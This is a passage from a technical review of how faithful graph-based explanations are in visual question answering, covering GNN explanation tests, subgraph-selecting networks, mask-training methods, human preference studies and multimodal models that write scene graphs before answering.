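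They also show that common necessity scores don't penalise explanations for including irrelevant edges. Suppose that one explanation of "red" consists of the "left of" edge and another of all six edges in the desk graph. Deleting all of either explanation removes the relevant edge, so fidelity+ may be the same for both. They instead delete a fixed number of the explanation's edges. If the test deletes one at random, it always removes the relevant edge from the short explanation but removes it from the long one only one time in six. In an experiment, this kind of score fell from 54 to 34 when the explanation grew from 30% of the edges to 90%, while the older random-deletion score rose from 18 to 21.

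An explanation with a perfect faithfulness score can still be useless. Azzolin and colleagues prove that if an ordinary graph neural network never gives two different inputs the same vector, the only perfectly faithful explanation of its answer about a whole graph is the whole graph, whatever the network has learned.

### Redundant evidence and unstable explanations

When several edges support the same answer, a network can display any of them. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that networks differing only in their random starting point gave different explanations. They traced this to redundancy, which arises when training does too little to make explanations concise. Combining the explanations of several networks helped.

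A single network can also produce inconsistent explanations. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, ran networks on a graph, then on the explanation the networks had produced. The second explanation often differed from the first, mainly in edges that weren't part of the known correct explanation.

The direct cause is message passing. The network scores an edge using the vectors of its two nodes, and in the second run many of those nodes' neighbours have less weight, so the vectors and the scores change. Tai and colleagues propose that edges the network has learned to treat as important keep their scores, while the scores of other edges depend on their surroundings. Their evidence is correlations between changes in an edge's score and changes around it, which fit this explanation but don't prove it.

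Their correction lowers the score of unstable edges. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are an edge's scores in the two runs, its new score is

$$\tilde{m} = \max\left(0,\ (1 - \eta\,|m_1 - m_2|)\,m_1\right)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that for the desk question (blue cup, on, desk) scores 0.8 and then 0.3, while (red cup, left of, laptop) scores 0.7 both times. With $\eta = 1$, the first edge drops to 0.4 and the second stays at 0.7, so the relevant edge now ranks higher. This adds about 4–6% to the computation. But stability doesn't establish faithfulness, because a network could give the same irrelevant edge a high score every time.

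### Explanations that only encode the answer

In a self-explainable network, the part that selects the subgraph has access to the whole graph. It could predict the answer itself and encode it in the selection, for example by selecting the desk whenever the answer is "red" and the woman whenever it is "blue". The second part, which answers from the subgraph, would only have to learn this code, so the network could reach perfect accuracy while giving a desk as the explanation for "red".

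Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) prove in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* that several popular training methods allow this as an optimal solution. They also found that it happens in ordinary training. In one task, networks had to decide whether a graph contained more red or blue nodes. Every graph also had one green and one violet node, which were irrelevant, yet some networks gave these as their explanations.

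Deletion tests can miss nodes that affect the answer. Suppose the network selects the green node when there are at least as many red nodes as blue ones, and the violet node otherwise. If a test deletes everything except the green node, the red and blue counts are both zero, so the network still selects green and gives the same answer. The green node then seems sufficient, even though the original selection depended on the red and blue nodes.

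The paper's alternative, the extension sufficiency test (EST), keeps the explanation and adds back different parts of the rest:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R,G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(g(G),\, g(G')\big)$$

where $d$ measures how much the answer changes. One graph $G'$ might contain the green node and only the blue nodes, which would change the answer and expose the explanation. Trying every combination is usually impractical, so the researchers tried 50 per graph and rejected an explanation if any of them changed the answer. These are some of their results for networks with normal training, tuned to favour small explanations:

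| Network and task | Typical explanation | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | Rejected by deleting everything else | Rejected by deleting random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIR, more red or blue nodes | green or violet node | 98% | 70% | 28% | 30% |
| SMGNN, handwritten digits | background | 87% | 100% | 69% | 96% |
| DIR, positive or negative sentences | punctuation and common words | 83% | 50% | 38% | 14% |
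| SMGNN, same sentences | emotional words | 83% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| GSAT, handwritten digits | the digit | 95% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| GSAT, same sentences | the whole graph | 84% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

EST was the most reliable of the tests at catching irrelevant explanations, but it still missed many. For one network on the red-and-blue task, it rejected only 48% of the explanations known to be unfaithful, while the test that deletes everything else rejected 12%. EST can also reject a faithful explanation because a partial graph is unlike the graphs the network was trained on. And it doesn't detect padding, so an explanation that includes everything passes automatically, as the last row shows.

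Azzolin and colleagues also produced networks whose explanations closely matched the ones people considered correct, even though the networks relied on other information too. Agreement with human annotations is therefore evidence that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful.

### Do graphs help people predict errors?

None of these scores measures how useful an explanation is, which has to be tested with people. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) had 90 people predict whether a VQA system would answer questions about photographs correctly. Before each prediction, participants saw the image, the question and, in some trials, an explanation, but not the system's answer. Afterward, they saw the correct answer and the system's five most likely answers. The study left out yes-or-no and counting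 questions.

The researchers took the human-annotated scene graph from Visual Genome and kept only the objects in the regions the system paid most attention to. The system itself didn't use a scene graph. There were six groups of 15 people. One group saw no explanations, one saw the filtered graph with boxes around objects and a short text, three saw different kinds of attention map, and one saw every type of explanation.

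People who saw explanations were better at predicting the system's errors than people who did not (p < 0.0001), but the gain was not statistically significant when the system was right (p = 0.061). Seeing every type of explanation was no better than seeing fewer, and in interviews some participants said there was too much information or that the explanations conflicted.

This is encouraging but limited evidence for graphs. No group saw the scene graph without the boxes and text, so we can't tell what the graph contributed. With 15 people per group and dozens of predictions from each, the p-values may also overstate the certainty. Sessions lasted up to an hour and explanations took time to read, so people in the group without explanations made about 275 predictions each, compared with 84 in the group with the graph. If practice helped, this difference would have favored the group without explanations.

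The participants also rated how helpful each explanation was before making their prediction. Higher ratings were associated with better predictions when the system was right, but with worse predictions when it was wrong.

Attention maps, another kind of explanation, also give reason for caution. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021), they did not improve people's predictions of whether a VQA model would answer correctly. The predictions were 57.2% accurate without explanations and 56.9% accurate with attention maps. People tended to expect a correct answer when the map highlighted a relevant part of the image.

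Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people, using answers from language models rather than graphs. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies. If the same is true of graphs, a clean-up step like GraphThinker's, which makes a graph more coherent without checking it against the video, could remove inconsistencies that help people avoid relying on wrong answers.

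## Subgraphs selected by the answering network or by an explainer

Tilli and Vu (2024), in *Intrinsic Subgraph Generation for Interpretable Graph based Visual Question Answering*, built a network that selects a few nodes of a scene graph while it answers and displays them as its explanation. They compared this method with separate explainers run on the same network after it had answered. They tested each method by scrambling the nodes it chose to see how far accuracy fell, and by asking people which explanations they preferred. The two tests ranked the methods differently.

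### How the network chooses its nodes

The network receives a question and a human-annotated graph from GQA, but not the photograph. As in GraphVQA, instruction vectors guide the message passing, which here has four layers. Each node's starting vector combines the object's name, up to three attributes and the position of its bounding box.

In the first three layers, messages pass along every edge. In the fourth, the network compares each node's current vector $x_i$ with an instruction vector $q$:

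$$s_i = \sigma\left(\frac{x_i^\top q}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vectors, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The nodes with the highest scores, such as the top 15%, get a mask value $m_i$ of 1, and all others get 0. An edge counts only if the mask keeps both of its nodes, so $\gamma_{ij} = m_i m_j$. The update in the fourth layer is

$$x_i' = \alpha_{ii}\,\Theta x_i + \sum_{j \in N(i)} \gamma_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,\Theta x_j$$

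where $\Theta$ is a trained matrix and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention that node $i$ gives to its neighbour $j$. The network then sets the vectors of the dropped nodes to zero and pools the rest into one vector. It predicts the answer from this vector and a vector for the whole question.

For the desk question, if the mask kept two nodes, they would ideally be the red cup and the laptop. The fourth layer would then block all messages from the blue cup and the desk.

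### Training through a yes-or-no choice

A network learns from gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each of its numbers would affect its error. A tiny change in a node's score usually leaves the same nodes at the top, so the mask stays the same and the gradient is zero. At the exact point where two nodes swap places, the mask changes abruptly and the gradient is undefined. Ordinary training would therefore give the network no information about which nodes to select.

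Tilli and Vu's first study used I-MLE, a method from *Implicit MLE* (2021) for training networks that contain discrete choices. It works as follows:

1. Add random noise $\epsilon$ to the scores $\theta$ and select the $k$ highest. This gives the mask $z$.
2. Answer the question with this mask, and calculate how the error $L$ would respond if each entry of the mask could change slightly. This gives the gradient $\nabla_z L$.
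3. Shift the scores in the direction that reduces the error, $\theta' = \theta - \lambda \nabla_z L$, and select the $k$ highest again with the same noise.
4. Use the difference between the two masks as the missing gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta L \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\mathrm{top}_k(\theta + \epsilon) - \mathrm{top}_k(\theta' + \epsilon)\right]$$

The step size $\lambda$ matters a great deal. Suppose the network has to keep two nodes of the desk graph and wrongly picks the laptop and the blue cup. The made-up figures below leave out the woman and the phone, whose scores and gradients are zero.

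| Node | Score with noise | Gradient of the error | Shifted score, λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| laptop | 1.5 | −0.1 | **1.51** | **1.6** | 2.5 |
| blue cup | 1.4 | 0.4 | **1.36** | 1.0 | −2.6 |
| red cup | 1.2 | −0.5 | 1.25 | **1.7** | **6.2** |
| desk | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.33 | 0.6 | **3.3** |

The bold figures mark the new top two. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the selection doesn't change, so the network learns nothing. With $\lambda = 1$, the red cup replaces the blue one, so training raises the red cup's score and lowers the blue cup's. With $\lambda = 10$, the error's gradient outweighs the original scores. The desk replaces the laptop, so training lowers the laptop's score even though including the laptop reduces the error.

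Minervini, Franceschi and Niepert (2022), in *Adaptive Perturbation-Based Gradient Estimation for Discrete Latent Variable Models*, describe this as a trade-off between gradients that are nearly always zero and gradients that are biased. Their method, AIMLE, adjusts the step size during training. It sets

$$\lambda = \alpha\,\frac{\lVert\theta\rVert}{\lVert\nabla_z L\rVert}$$

so that the shift is a fraction $\alpha$ of the size of the scores. If a training example yields too few non-zero gradients on average (the usual target is one), $\alpha$ rises by a small fixed amount. Otherwise it falls. AIMLE also shifts the scores in both directions and compares the two resulting masks, which gives a more accurate estimate than a shift in one direction.

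SIMPLE, from Ahmed, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *SIMPLE*, needs no step size. It still uses a yes-or-no mask to answer, but calculates gradients from the exact probability $\mu_i$ that each node is in the selection:

$$\nabla_\theta L \approx \partial_\theta\,\mu(\theta)\,\nabla_z L$$

Suppose there are only three nodes, with separate probabilities of 0.8 for the laptop, 0.6 for the red cup and 0.5 for the blue cup. If exactly two must be chosen, the probabilities become 0.87, 0.65 and 0.48, which add up to 2. They change smoothly with the scores, so they have useful gradients. Listing every possible selection would be impractical for a large graph, but Ahmed and colleagues calculate the probabilities by adding one node at a time, in a number of steps proportional to $nk$ for $n$ nodes. The method is still an approximation, because it treats the mask as if it changed by the same amount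 as these probabilities.

The fourth approach makes the choice gradual. Xie and Ermon (2019), in *Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations*, add random noise from the Gumbel distribution to the scores, then replace the top-$k$ step with $k$ rounds of softmax, each of which reduces the weight of nodes already chosen. This gives a soft mask, such as 0.9 for the laptop, 0.6 for the blue cup and 0.5 for the red cup. A temperature setting determines how close these values are to 0 or 1. A higher temperature gives steadier gradients, but Xie and Ermon warn that the network may optimise something far from its true objective.

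### Explainers that run after the answer

The rival methods take the trained network as it is. *GNNExplainer* learns a separate soft mask for each answer. In the original version, the mask $M$ applies to the edges of the graph, with adjacency matrix $A$, and gradient descent looks for the mask that minimises

$$-\log P\left(Y = \hat{y} \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\ X\right)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the answer that the network gave and $X$ holds the node vectors. Further terms penalise large masks and values that are neither close to 0 nor close to 1. Finally, the program removes the low values. Tilli and Vu put the mask on nodes instead, and kept as many nodes as their own network did.

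Vu and Thai present PGMExplainer in *PGM-Explainer* (2020). According to *Graph Neural Networks Intersect Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2022), the program repeatedly alters the features of randomly chosen nodes and records which nodes it altered and how the prediction changed. It then narrows these records to the relevant nodes and fits a Bayesian network, a graph of conditional probabilities. For the desk question, this graph might show that altering the laptop affects the answer only when the red cup is left unaltered. Vu and Thai emphasise that earlier explainers, which add up separate contributions, can't express such dependencies.

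Integrated Gradients gradually changes a blank input into the real one, measures at each step how strongly the answer responds to each feature, and adds up the results. *GNNExplainer* argues that gradient methods are unsuitable for graphs, because an edge is either present or absent and the gradient may be large only over a very small part of the range between the two.

### Accuracy, scrambling and preference

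Tilli and Vu's network answered 94.79% of GQA's validation questions correctly when it kept only 15% of the nodes in its last layer, or about three nodes in a GQA graph of average size. This accuracy matches that of the best version of GraphVQA, which uses every node. Accuracy fell to 93.20% when the network kept half of the nodes and to 77.88% when it kept 10%.

Tilli and Vu tested whether an explanation was necessary for the answer by replacing the vectors of its nodes, and of the edges between them, with random ones. This leaves the shape of the graph intact, so the network can pass messages as usual. They ran the test on a random tenth of the validation questions, about 13,200.

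They also measured how often an explanation's nodes matched words in the answer or the question. If $Q_i$ is the set of words in question $i$ that can match a node, and $S_i$ is the set of node names in its explanation, the overlap with the question is

$$P_Q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|Q_i \cap S_i|}{|Q_i|}$$

The overlap with the answer is the share of explanations that include the object named in the answer, measured only on questions whose answer is an object.

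For the preference test, 16 people each compared 18 pairs of explanations and chose the better one in each pair, or called the two equally good or equally bad. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, converted these choices into scores. A method with score $p_a$ should beat one with score $p_b$ in a fraction $p_a/(p_a+p_b)$ of comparisons.

| Source of the explanation | Preference score | Overlap with answer | Overlap with question | Accuracy after scrambling |
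|---|---|---|---|---|
| the network's own selection | 0.52 | 75.15% | 78.35% | 37.13% |
| GNNExplainer | 0.35 | 89.12% | 59.67% | 33.28% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.09 | 8.14% | 39.95% | 33.28% |
| random nodes | 0.04 | 30.59% | 29.79% | 52.10% |
| PGMExplainer | – | 22.37% | 24.67% | 69.46% |

By these scores, people would prefer the network's own selection to GNNExplainer's about 60% of the time. Each pair of methods had only 48 judgements, so a lead of this size could be due to chance. GNNExplainer scored higher on open questions (0.48 to 0.32), while the network's own selection scored higher on questions that combine conditions with "and" or "or" (0.53 to 0.26).

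Scrambling the selected nodes lowered accuracy by about 58 percentage points, compared with 43 for random nodes, which shows that the selected nodes mattered. But 43 points is a surprisingly large loss for nodes chosen without regard to the question, and suggests that random vectors disrupt the network as well as removing information. The three lowest scores are also below the 41% that Hudson and Manning's network achieved using GQA's questions alone. At that level there may be no useful evidence left to remove, so the test can't establish which of the three explanations mattered most.

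There are other reasons to be cautious about the tie between GNNExplainer and Integrated Gradients. The paper notes that Integrated Gradients, unlike GNNExplainer, was not limited to 15% of the graph, and a method that can choose more nodes will tend to do more damage. The two methods also have identical scores, to two decimal places, in all five networks in the paper's appendix, although the nodes they select overlap with answers and questions to very different degrees. Different selections are unlikely to produce identical scores, but this could happen if the test scrambled the same nodes for both methods, perhaps the whole graph. The paper offers no explanation. Every scrambling score for the network that keeps 15% of nodes also matches the corresponding score for the network that keeps 25%. An error in the records seems possible.

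All these figures come from human-annotated graphs. Souza and colleagues' results suggest that the network might do much worse on graphs predicted from photographs. The tests also provide little evidence about the first premise of the argument, because they use the annotated graph as the ground truth for the picture.

### Preference and dependence

If the scrambling scores are correct, the answers depended heavily on the nodes Integrated Gradients selected, yet people disliked its explanations. The method tied for the largest loss of accuracy, but its preference score of 0.09 was close to that of random nodes. Its nodes included the answer's object in only 8% of cases, so most of its explanations must have looked irrelevant.

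Tilli and Vu calculated the correlation between each automatic score and people's preferences. A correlation of 1 or −1 is perfect. For scrambling, we expect a negative correlation, because accuracy after scrambling should be lower when the explanation is better.

| Automatic score | Correlation with preference scores | Correlation of the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| overlap with question | 0.99 | 1.00 |
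| overlap with answer | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| accuracy after scrambling | −0.48 | −0.32 |

They conclude that all three scores can stand in for human judgement, but the evidence doesn't support this for the scrambling test. The correlations rest on only four methods, since PGMExplainer wasn't in the preference test, and the negative figure for scrambling depends on the random explainer. Without it, the published numbers give a correlation of about +0.80. Among the three real methods, people preferred the explanation whose removal did the least damage. Three methods are far too few to establish a general rule, but these results don't support the idea that people can recognise what an answer depended on.

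The high correlation for question words is stronger evidence, though still weak. If the overlap score were unrelated to preference, it would still rank four methods in the same order as people did one time in 24 by chance.

Participants might have favoured explanations that repeat the question's words because they had to work out for themselves which objects were relevant. They saw the photograph, the question, the network's answer and the correct answer, and were asked to judge whether the highlighted nodes formed a valid explanation. The display also showed edges without their names, so for the desk question a participant would have seen a line between the red cup and the laptop, but not the words "left of".

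A program that ignored the network and highlighted every object named in the question would get a perfect overlap score. For the desk question, it would highlight both cups and the laptop. Highlighting only the blue cup and the laptop would also get a perfect score, because "cup" matches either cup. Such explanations might please people, but they would be the same for a network that always answered "red". Overlap with the question therefore measures plausibility, and a high score is no evidence for the second premise, that the answer depended on the part shown.

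### Comparing the four ways to train the mask

In their later comparison of sampling methods, Tilli and Vu trained similar networks with I-MLE, AIMLE, SIMPLE and the Gumbel method. They replaced the word vectors with vectors from CLIP, a model trained to match text with images, and kept a fixed number of nodes (from two to six) instead of a percentage.

| Training method | Accuracy | Overlap with answer | Overlap with question |
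|---|---|---|---|
| no mask | 92.1% | – | – |
| AIMLE | 93.3% | 92.7% | 80.9% |
| SIMPLE | 91.1% | 84.5% | 73.6% |
| I-MLE | 81.1% | 65.2% | 72.9% |
| Gumbel | 30.6% | – | – |

These are averages over different numbers of nodes and different batch sizes (the number of examples the network processes between updates). The best AIMLE network scored 94.61% and the best network without a mask scored 94.57%, so the mask barely affected accuracy. AIMLE also reached 94.26% with only two nodes. The drop to 77.88% in the first study, when the network kept 10% of the nodes, therefore probably happened because of how that network was trained or because small graphs kept fewer than two nodes, not because two nodes are too few.

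I-MLE can work despite its low average in the comparison, since it produced the 94.79% in the first study. Its step size was 10 in every comparison run, while AIMLE adjusted its own. Tilli and Vu suggest that I-MLE needed more tuning and longer training. They attribute the Gumbel method's failure to the bias and variance that a soft mask introduces, and they left the method out of the rest of the study.

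Sixty people then compared explanations from the other three methods, giving 1,080 judgements. In 44% of them, the two explanations tied.

| Training method | Preferred | Tied | Not preferred | Published preference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMLE | 226 | 339 | 155 | 0.17 |
| SIMPLE | 200 | 257 | 263 | −0.07 |
| I-MLE | 181 | 350 | 189 | −0.10 |

(These scores use a different scale from those in the first study, and can be negative.)

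The methods rank in the same order by preference as on both overlap scores, and the correlation with preference was 0.99 for question words and 0.795 for answers. But three methods would match a given order by chance one time in six, and the order of the last two depends on how the researchers counted ties. They gave each tie a weight of one sixth to emphasise clear preferences. In the first study, a tie counted as half a win for each method. By that rule, I-MLE would have 356 points and SIMPLE 328.5, so I-MLE would move into second place and the correlation of the rankings would fall from 1 to 0.5. AIMLE ranks first under both rules.

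The later study has no scrambling test, so it provides no direct evidence of which training method produces the most faithful explanations. AIMLE's explanations were the most popular and overlapped most with the questions and answers, but the same could be true of explanations that had little effect on the answer.

### Does the answer use only the subgraph?

In Tilli and Vu's model, the mask acts only in the last of the four layers. The first three layers of message passing have already mixed each node's vector with those of its neighbours, so the kept nodes can contain information from the dropped ones. The design therefore does not guarantee the third premise, that nothing outside the displayed part mattered, even though Tilli and Vu write that the prediction uses only the nodes in the selected subgraph.

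The desk graph shows how far this mixing could go. Suppose that messages pass both ways along each edge, and that in every layer each node's new vector is the plain average of its own vector and its neighbours' vectors. The mask then keeps only the red cup and the laptop in the fourth layer. The table shows where the contents of their vectors come from:

| Vector | Red cup | Laptop | Blue cup | Desk |
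|---|---|---|---|---|
| red cup at the start | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| red cup after layer 1 | 33% | 33% | 0% | 33% |
| red cup after layer 2 | 28% | 28% | 17% | 28% |
| red cup after layer 3 | 23% | 29% | 19% | 29% |
| laptop after layer 3 | 22% | 28% | 22% | 28% |
| both kept nodes after the masked layer | 22% | 29% | 20% | 29% |

About half of what reaches the final prediction comes from the blue cup and the desk, which the explanation leaves out. Only the woman and the phone have no influence, because no edge connects them to the other objects. GQA's graphs are more densely connected than this one, so information could spread further in them.

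This is an inference from the design, and the real shares are unknown. The trained network weights its neighbours by attention and adds each node's previous vector back after a layer, which could preserve more of the node's own information. The network might learn to ignore the blue cup completely, but training doesn't require this, since a correct answer earns the same reward wherever the information came from. The network could also gather all the information needed for the answer in the desk's vector and then select only the desk.

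The masked layer also has a smaller leak, because Tilli and Vu did not change how the attention weights are calculated. In a standard network of this kind, a node's weights for itself and all its neighbours add up to 1, so a dropped neighbour can still receive a share of the attention and weaken the messages that remain.

Some questions seem impossible to answer without such leaks. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether the picture contains pizza trays or hand soaps, and the network correctly answers "no". No small set of nodes can establish that, because a tray could be among the nodes left out. Information about the other nodes may have reached the selected ones, or the network may have learned that a tray would have been selected if there were one. Either way, the answer depends on nodes that the explanation doesn't show, unless the network answered from the wording of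 the question alone.

The later study's detailed results also fit this account. Two networks trained with SIMPLE each kept five nodes and differed only in batch size:

| Batch size | Accuracy | Overlap with answer | Overlap with question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 91.57% | 60.12% | 59.73% |
| 512 | 91.53% | 98.17% | 85.54% |

When the answer was an object, the first network left that object out of its explanation in 40% of cases and the second in 2%, yet the two were equally accurate overall. If the networks took their answers from the labels on the selected nodes, the first should have been noticeably less accurate. This evidence is only suggestive, because accuracy was measured on all questions and the omission rates only on those with an object as the answer.

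A direct test would scramble every dropped node before the first layer, keep the same mask and check whether the answer stays the same. Neither study reports such a test. The first study's appendix varies only the share of nodes kept, from 15% to 50%, and includes no network with a mask in an earlier layer. The software could probably run such a comparison, because the documentation for the study's code, ISubGVQA, lists a setting for masking thresholds and the paper gives a separate share for each layer.

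An earlier mask would make selection harder. Before any messages have passed, each cup's vector contains its own colour and position but nothing about the laptop. A mask in the first layer might therefore have to keep both cups, because their vectors wouldn't yet show which one was to the laptop's left. One solution would be to run the network twice, first on the whole graph to select nodes, then on the selected nodes alone to answer, starting again from their original vectors. This would stop dropped nodes from passing information through the messages. But the choice of nodes could still encode the answer, a problem that Azzolin and colleagues found in other self-explainable networks.

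## Graphs written or read by large multimodal models

Tilli and Vu's network passes messages along the graph's edges, while large multimodal models usually handle a graph as text. The graph can be part of the prompt, or the model can write it before answering.

### The desk graph as input and as output

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *360° Image Perception with MLLMs*, put a graph into a prompt as lists of nodes, attributes and relations. In their format, the desk graph would be:

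```
List of nodes: cup 1, cup 2, laptop 1, desk 1, woman 1, phone 1
Attribute relations:
  cup 1 → red
  cup 2 → blue
Spatial relations:
  cup 1 → left of → laptop 1
  cup 2 → right of → laptop 1
  cup 1 → on → desk 1
  cup 2 → on → desk 1
  laptop 1 → on → desk 1
  woman 1 → holding → phone 1
```

A model that writes its own graph usually includes only what the question seems to need. Batra, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SpatialThinker*, train a model to write objects with their positions in the image, followed by triples. For the desk question, it might write something like this, with made-up coordinates:

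```
{"objects": [
   {"id": "cup.1",    "bbox": [120, 310, 190, 400]},
   {"id": "laptop.1", "bbox": [260, 220, 560, 410]}],
 "relationships": [
   {"subject": "cup.1", "predicate": "left of", "object": "laptop.1"}]}
```

The required fields don't include colour, so unless the model adds it, the word "red" has to come from the image or from something else the model has written.

Some prompts have the model write a graph and then read it. In one from *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025), the model first receives the image, the question and the answer options, and writes a graph of whatever is relevant. It then receives that graph with the image and the question, and chooses an option. The graph may already reflect a choice, because the model had the options when it wrote it. Pandey and colleagues reduce this risk with a prompt that forbids the model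 to answer while it writes the graph, and that includes only the first question about each walk through a house. The model therefore can't fit the graph to particular answers to the later questions, but it could still fit it to an answer to the first.

### Rewards for nodes, boxes and relations

Batra and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to write 56,224 multiple-choice questions about Visual Genome's graphs. They ranked the questions for quality and difficulty, checked the answers with GPT-4o, and kept 7,587. For each question, a program made a small reference graph of the objects and relations that the question mentions. The desk question's reference graph would contain both cups, the laptop and the "left of" edge.

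The model learns by reinforcement learning to write a description of the image, a graph, its reasoning and an answer, in that order. If the format is invalid, the reward is zero. Otherwise it is

$$R = 0.1 + 0.2\,R_{\text{count}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{answer}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{answer}}\,R_{\text{box}}$$

$R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $R_{\text{box}}$ measures how well the boxes fit the reference boxes. If the model writes $n$ objects and $m$ relations, and the reference graph has $n^*$ and $m^*$ (at least one of each), then

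$$R_{\text{count}} = 0.7\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{|n-n^*|}{n^*}\right) + 0.3\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{|m-m^*|}{m^*}\right)$$

The count discourages the model from listing many extra boxes to raise the chance that some will fit. When Batra and colleagues added the box reward without the count, accuracy on held-out questions fell from 74.9% to 23.7%.

This reward does not check whether relations are true. With perfect boxes, the correct desk graph with the answer "red" scores 1.0, and so does a graph with the edge reversed to (laptop, left of, red cup) if the model still answers "red". The correct graph with the answer "blue" scores only 0.3.

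The 7-billion-parameter SpatialThinker averaged 70.5% over 14 benchmarks, up from 62.8% before training. A version that wrote reasoning but no graph, with rewards only for format and correct answers, averaged 67.2%. The two versions differ in both the graph and the rewards, so comparing them doesn't show how much either contributed.

Yang and colleagues use more data in *Scene Graph Thinking*, a method also called SaGe. Their program builds scene graphs from images, and a language model samples nodes and edges from them to write questions, answers and reasoning. The reasoning gives each object's name, box and estimated depth. The model first learns from 120,000 of these examples, then practises on 26,000 further questions with the reward

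$$R = \frac{g_1 + \dots + g_n}{n} + \frac{h_1 + \dots + h_n}{k} + R_{\text{answer}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of nodes in the reasoning. The node-grounded reward $g_i$ is 1 if another multimodal model judges that the box of node $i$ contains what the text describes, and 0 otherwise. The node-relevance reward $h_i$ favours the $k$ objects named in the question or answer, and connected objects that a language model judges necessary. The last two terms reward a correct answer and the right format. Yang and colleagues leave edges out of the reward because several relations can be valid for the same two objects. A response could therefore earn the full reward for the red cup and the laptop even if the cup is on the wrong side in its reasoning.

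The table gives accuracy for the 3-billion-parameter version on V\*, which tests perception of small details, and on the two parts of CVBench, which tests spatial understanding.

| Training | V\* | CVBench-2D | CVBench-3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 75.4% | 67.0% | 66.5% |
| examples with answers only | 79.1% | 72.8% | 66.4% |
| examples with object names | 79.9% | 72.3% | 65.7% |
| examples with names, boxes and depths | 83.2% | 75.5% | 69.7% |
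| the same, then rewards for answer and format | 85.9% | 76.2% | 69.3% |
| also the node-grounded reward | 85.0% | 74.6% | 67.6% |
| also the node-relevance reward | 87.1% | 76.9% | 71.5% |
| also both node rewards | 89.0% | 77.8% | 72.3% |

Naming the objects without giving their positions made little difference. Rewarding the model for accurate nodes, whether or not they were relevant, lowered all three scores, perhaps because the model listed conspicuous objects unrelated to the question.

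### Learning from altered graphs

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SceneAlign*, use graphs to produce examples of bad reasoning. GPT-4o writes a scene graph for an image and question, and the model in training writes its reasoning from all three. A program then alters the part of the graph that the reasoning used. The model writes new reasoning from the question and the altered graph, without the image. The four kinds of alteration could change the desk graph as follows:

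| Alteration | Result | Still true of the photograph? |
|---|---|---|
| swap | (laptop, left of, red cup) | no |
| replace | (blue cup, left of, laptop) | no |
| shorten | (red cup, left of, laptop) is missing | yes |
| over-elaborate | the reasoning also covers (woman, holding, phone) | yes |

So the training penalises missing and irrelevant evidence as well as false statements.

Another step keeps only altered graphs whose overlap with the original is between 0.3 and 0.7, to avoid examples too similar or too different. The published formula for overlap compares attributes and pairs of objects but ignores the names of relations. If the only change to a graph were from "left of" to "right of", the overlap would therefore be 1, and the program would discard a useful example for the desk question.

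The model then learns to prefer the original reasoning $\tau^+$ to the altered reasoning $\tau^-$ by Direct Preference Optimization, which minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, $\sigma$ converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. The context $x$ contains the image, the question and the original graph. Wang and colleagues argue that this training makes the model rely on the image. But the model could also lower the loss by comparing the reasoning with the text of the graph in its prompt.

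On HallusionBench, which tests whether models resist misleading images and assumptions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score rose from 34.3% to 58.3%. Training on the good reasoning alone raised it to 53.3%, so the altered graphs account for about 5 of the 24 points. On GQA, where questions depend directly on objects and relations, the same model's score rose only from 69.4% to 69.6%, and the 7-billion-parameter version's fell from 71.8% to 71.4%. Leaving out the swapped graphs lowered the smaller model's score on MMMU, a test of university subjects, from 50.7% to 47.6%. These results show that the altered graphs can help a model answer correctly, but not that its answers follow from its reasoning.

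### Does the graph explain the answer because it comes first?

A language model produces text in order, and each word can affect the words after it. A graph written before the answer can therefore be one of its causes, unlike an explanation written afterwards. Batra and colleagues express the order as

$$\pi(\mathbf{y} \mid \text{image}, \text{question}) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(s_t \mid \text{image}, \text{question}, s_{<t})\right)\pi(a \mid \text{image}, \text{question}, s_{\le T})$$

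where $s_1,\dots,s_T$ are the steps of the reasoning, including the graph, $a$ is the answer and $\mathbf{y}$ is the whole response. The final factor does contain the graph, but it also contains the image and the question. If the model takes the cup's colour directly from the photograph, it will answer "red" whatever it wrote about the laptop. It might also settle on "red" early and then write a graph to match.

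SpatialThinker and SaGe reward both good graphs and correct answers, but neither requires the model to get the answer from the graph. SpatialThinker withholds the box reward when the answer is wrong, which encourages good boxes and correct answers to occur together, but the model can still produce them separately.

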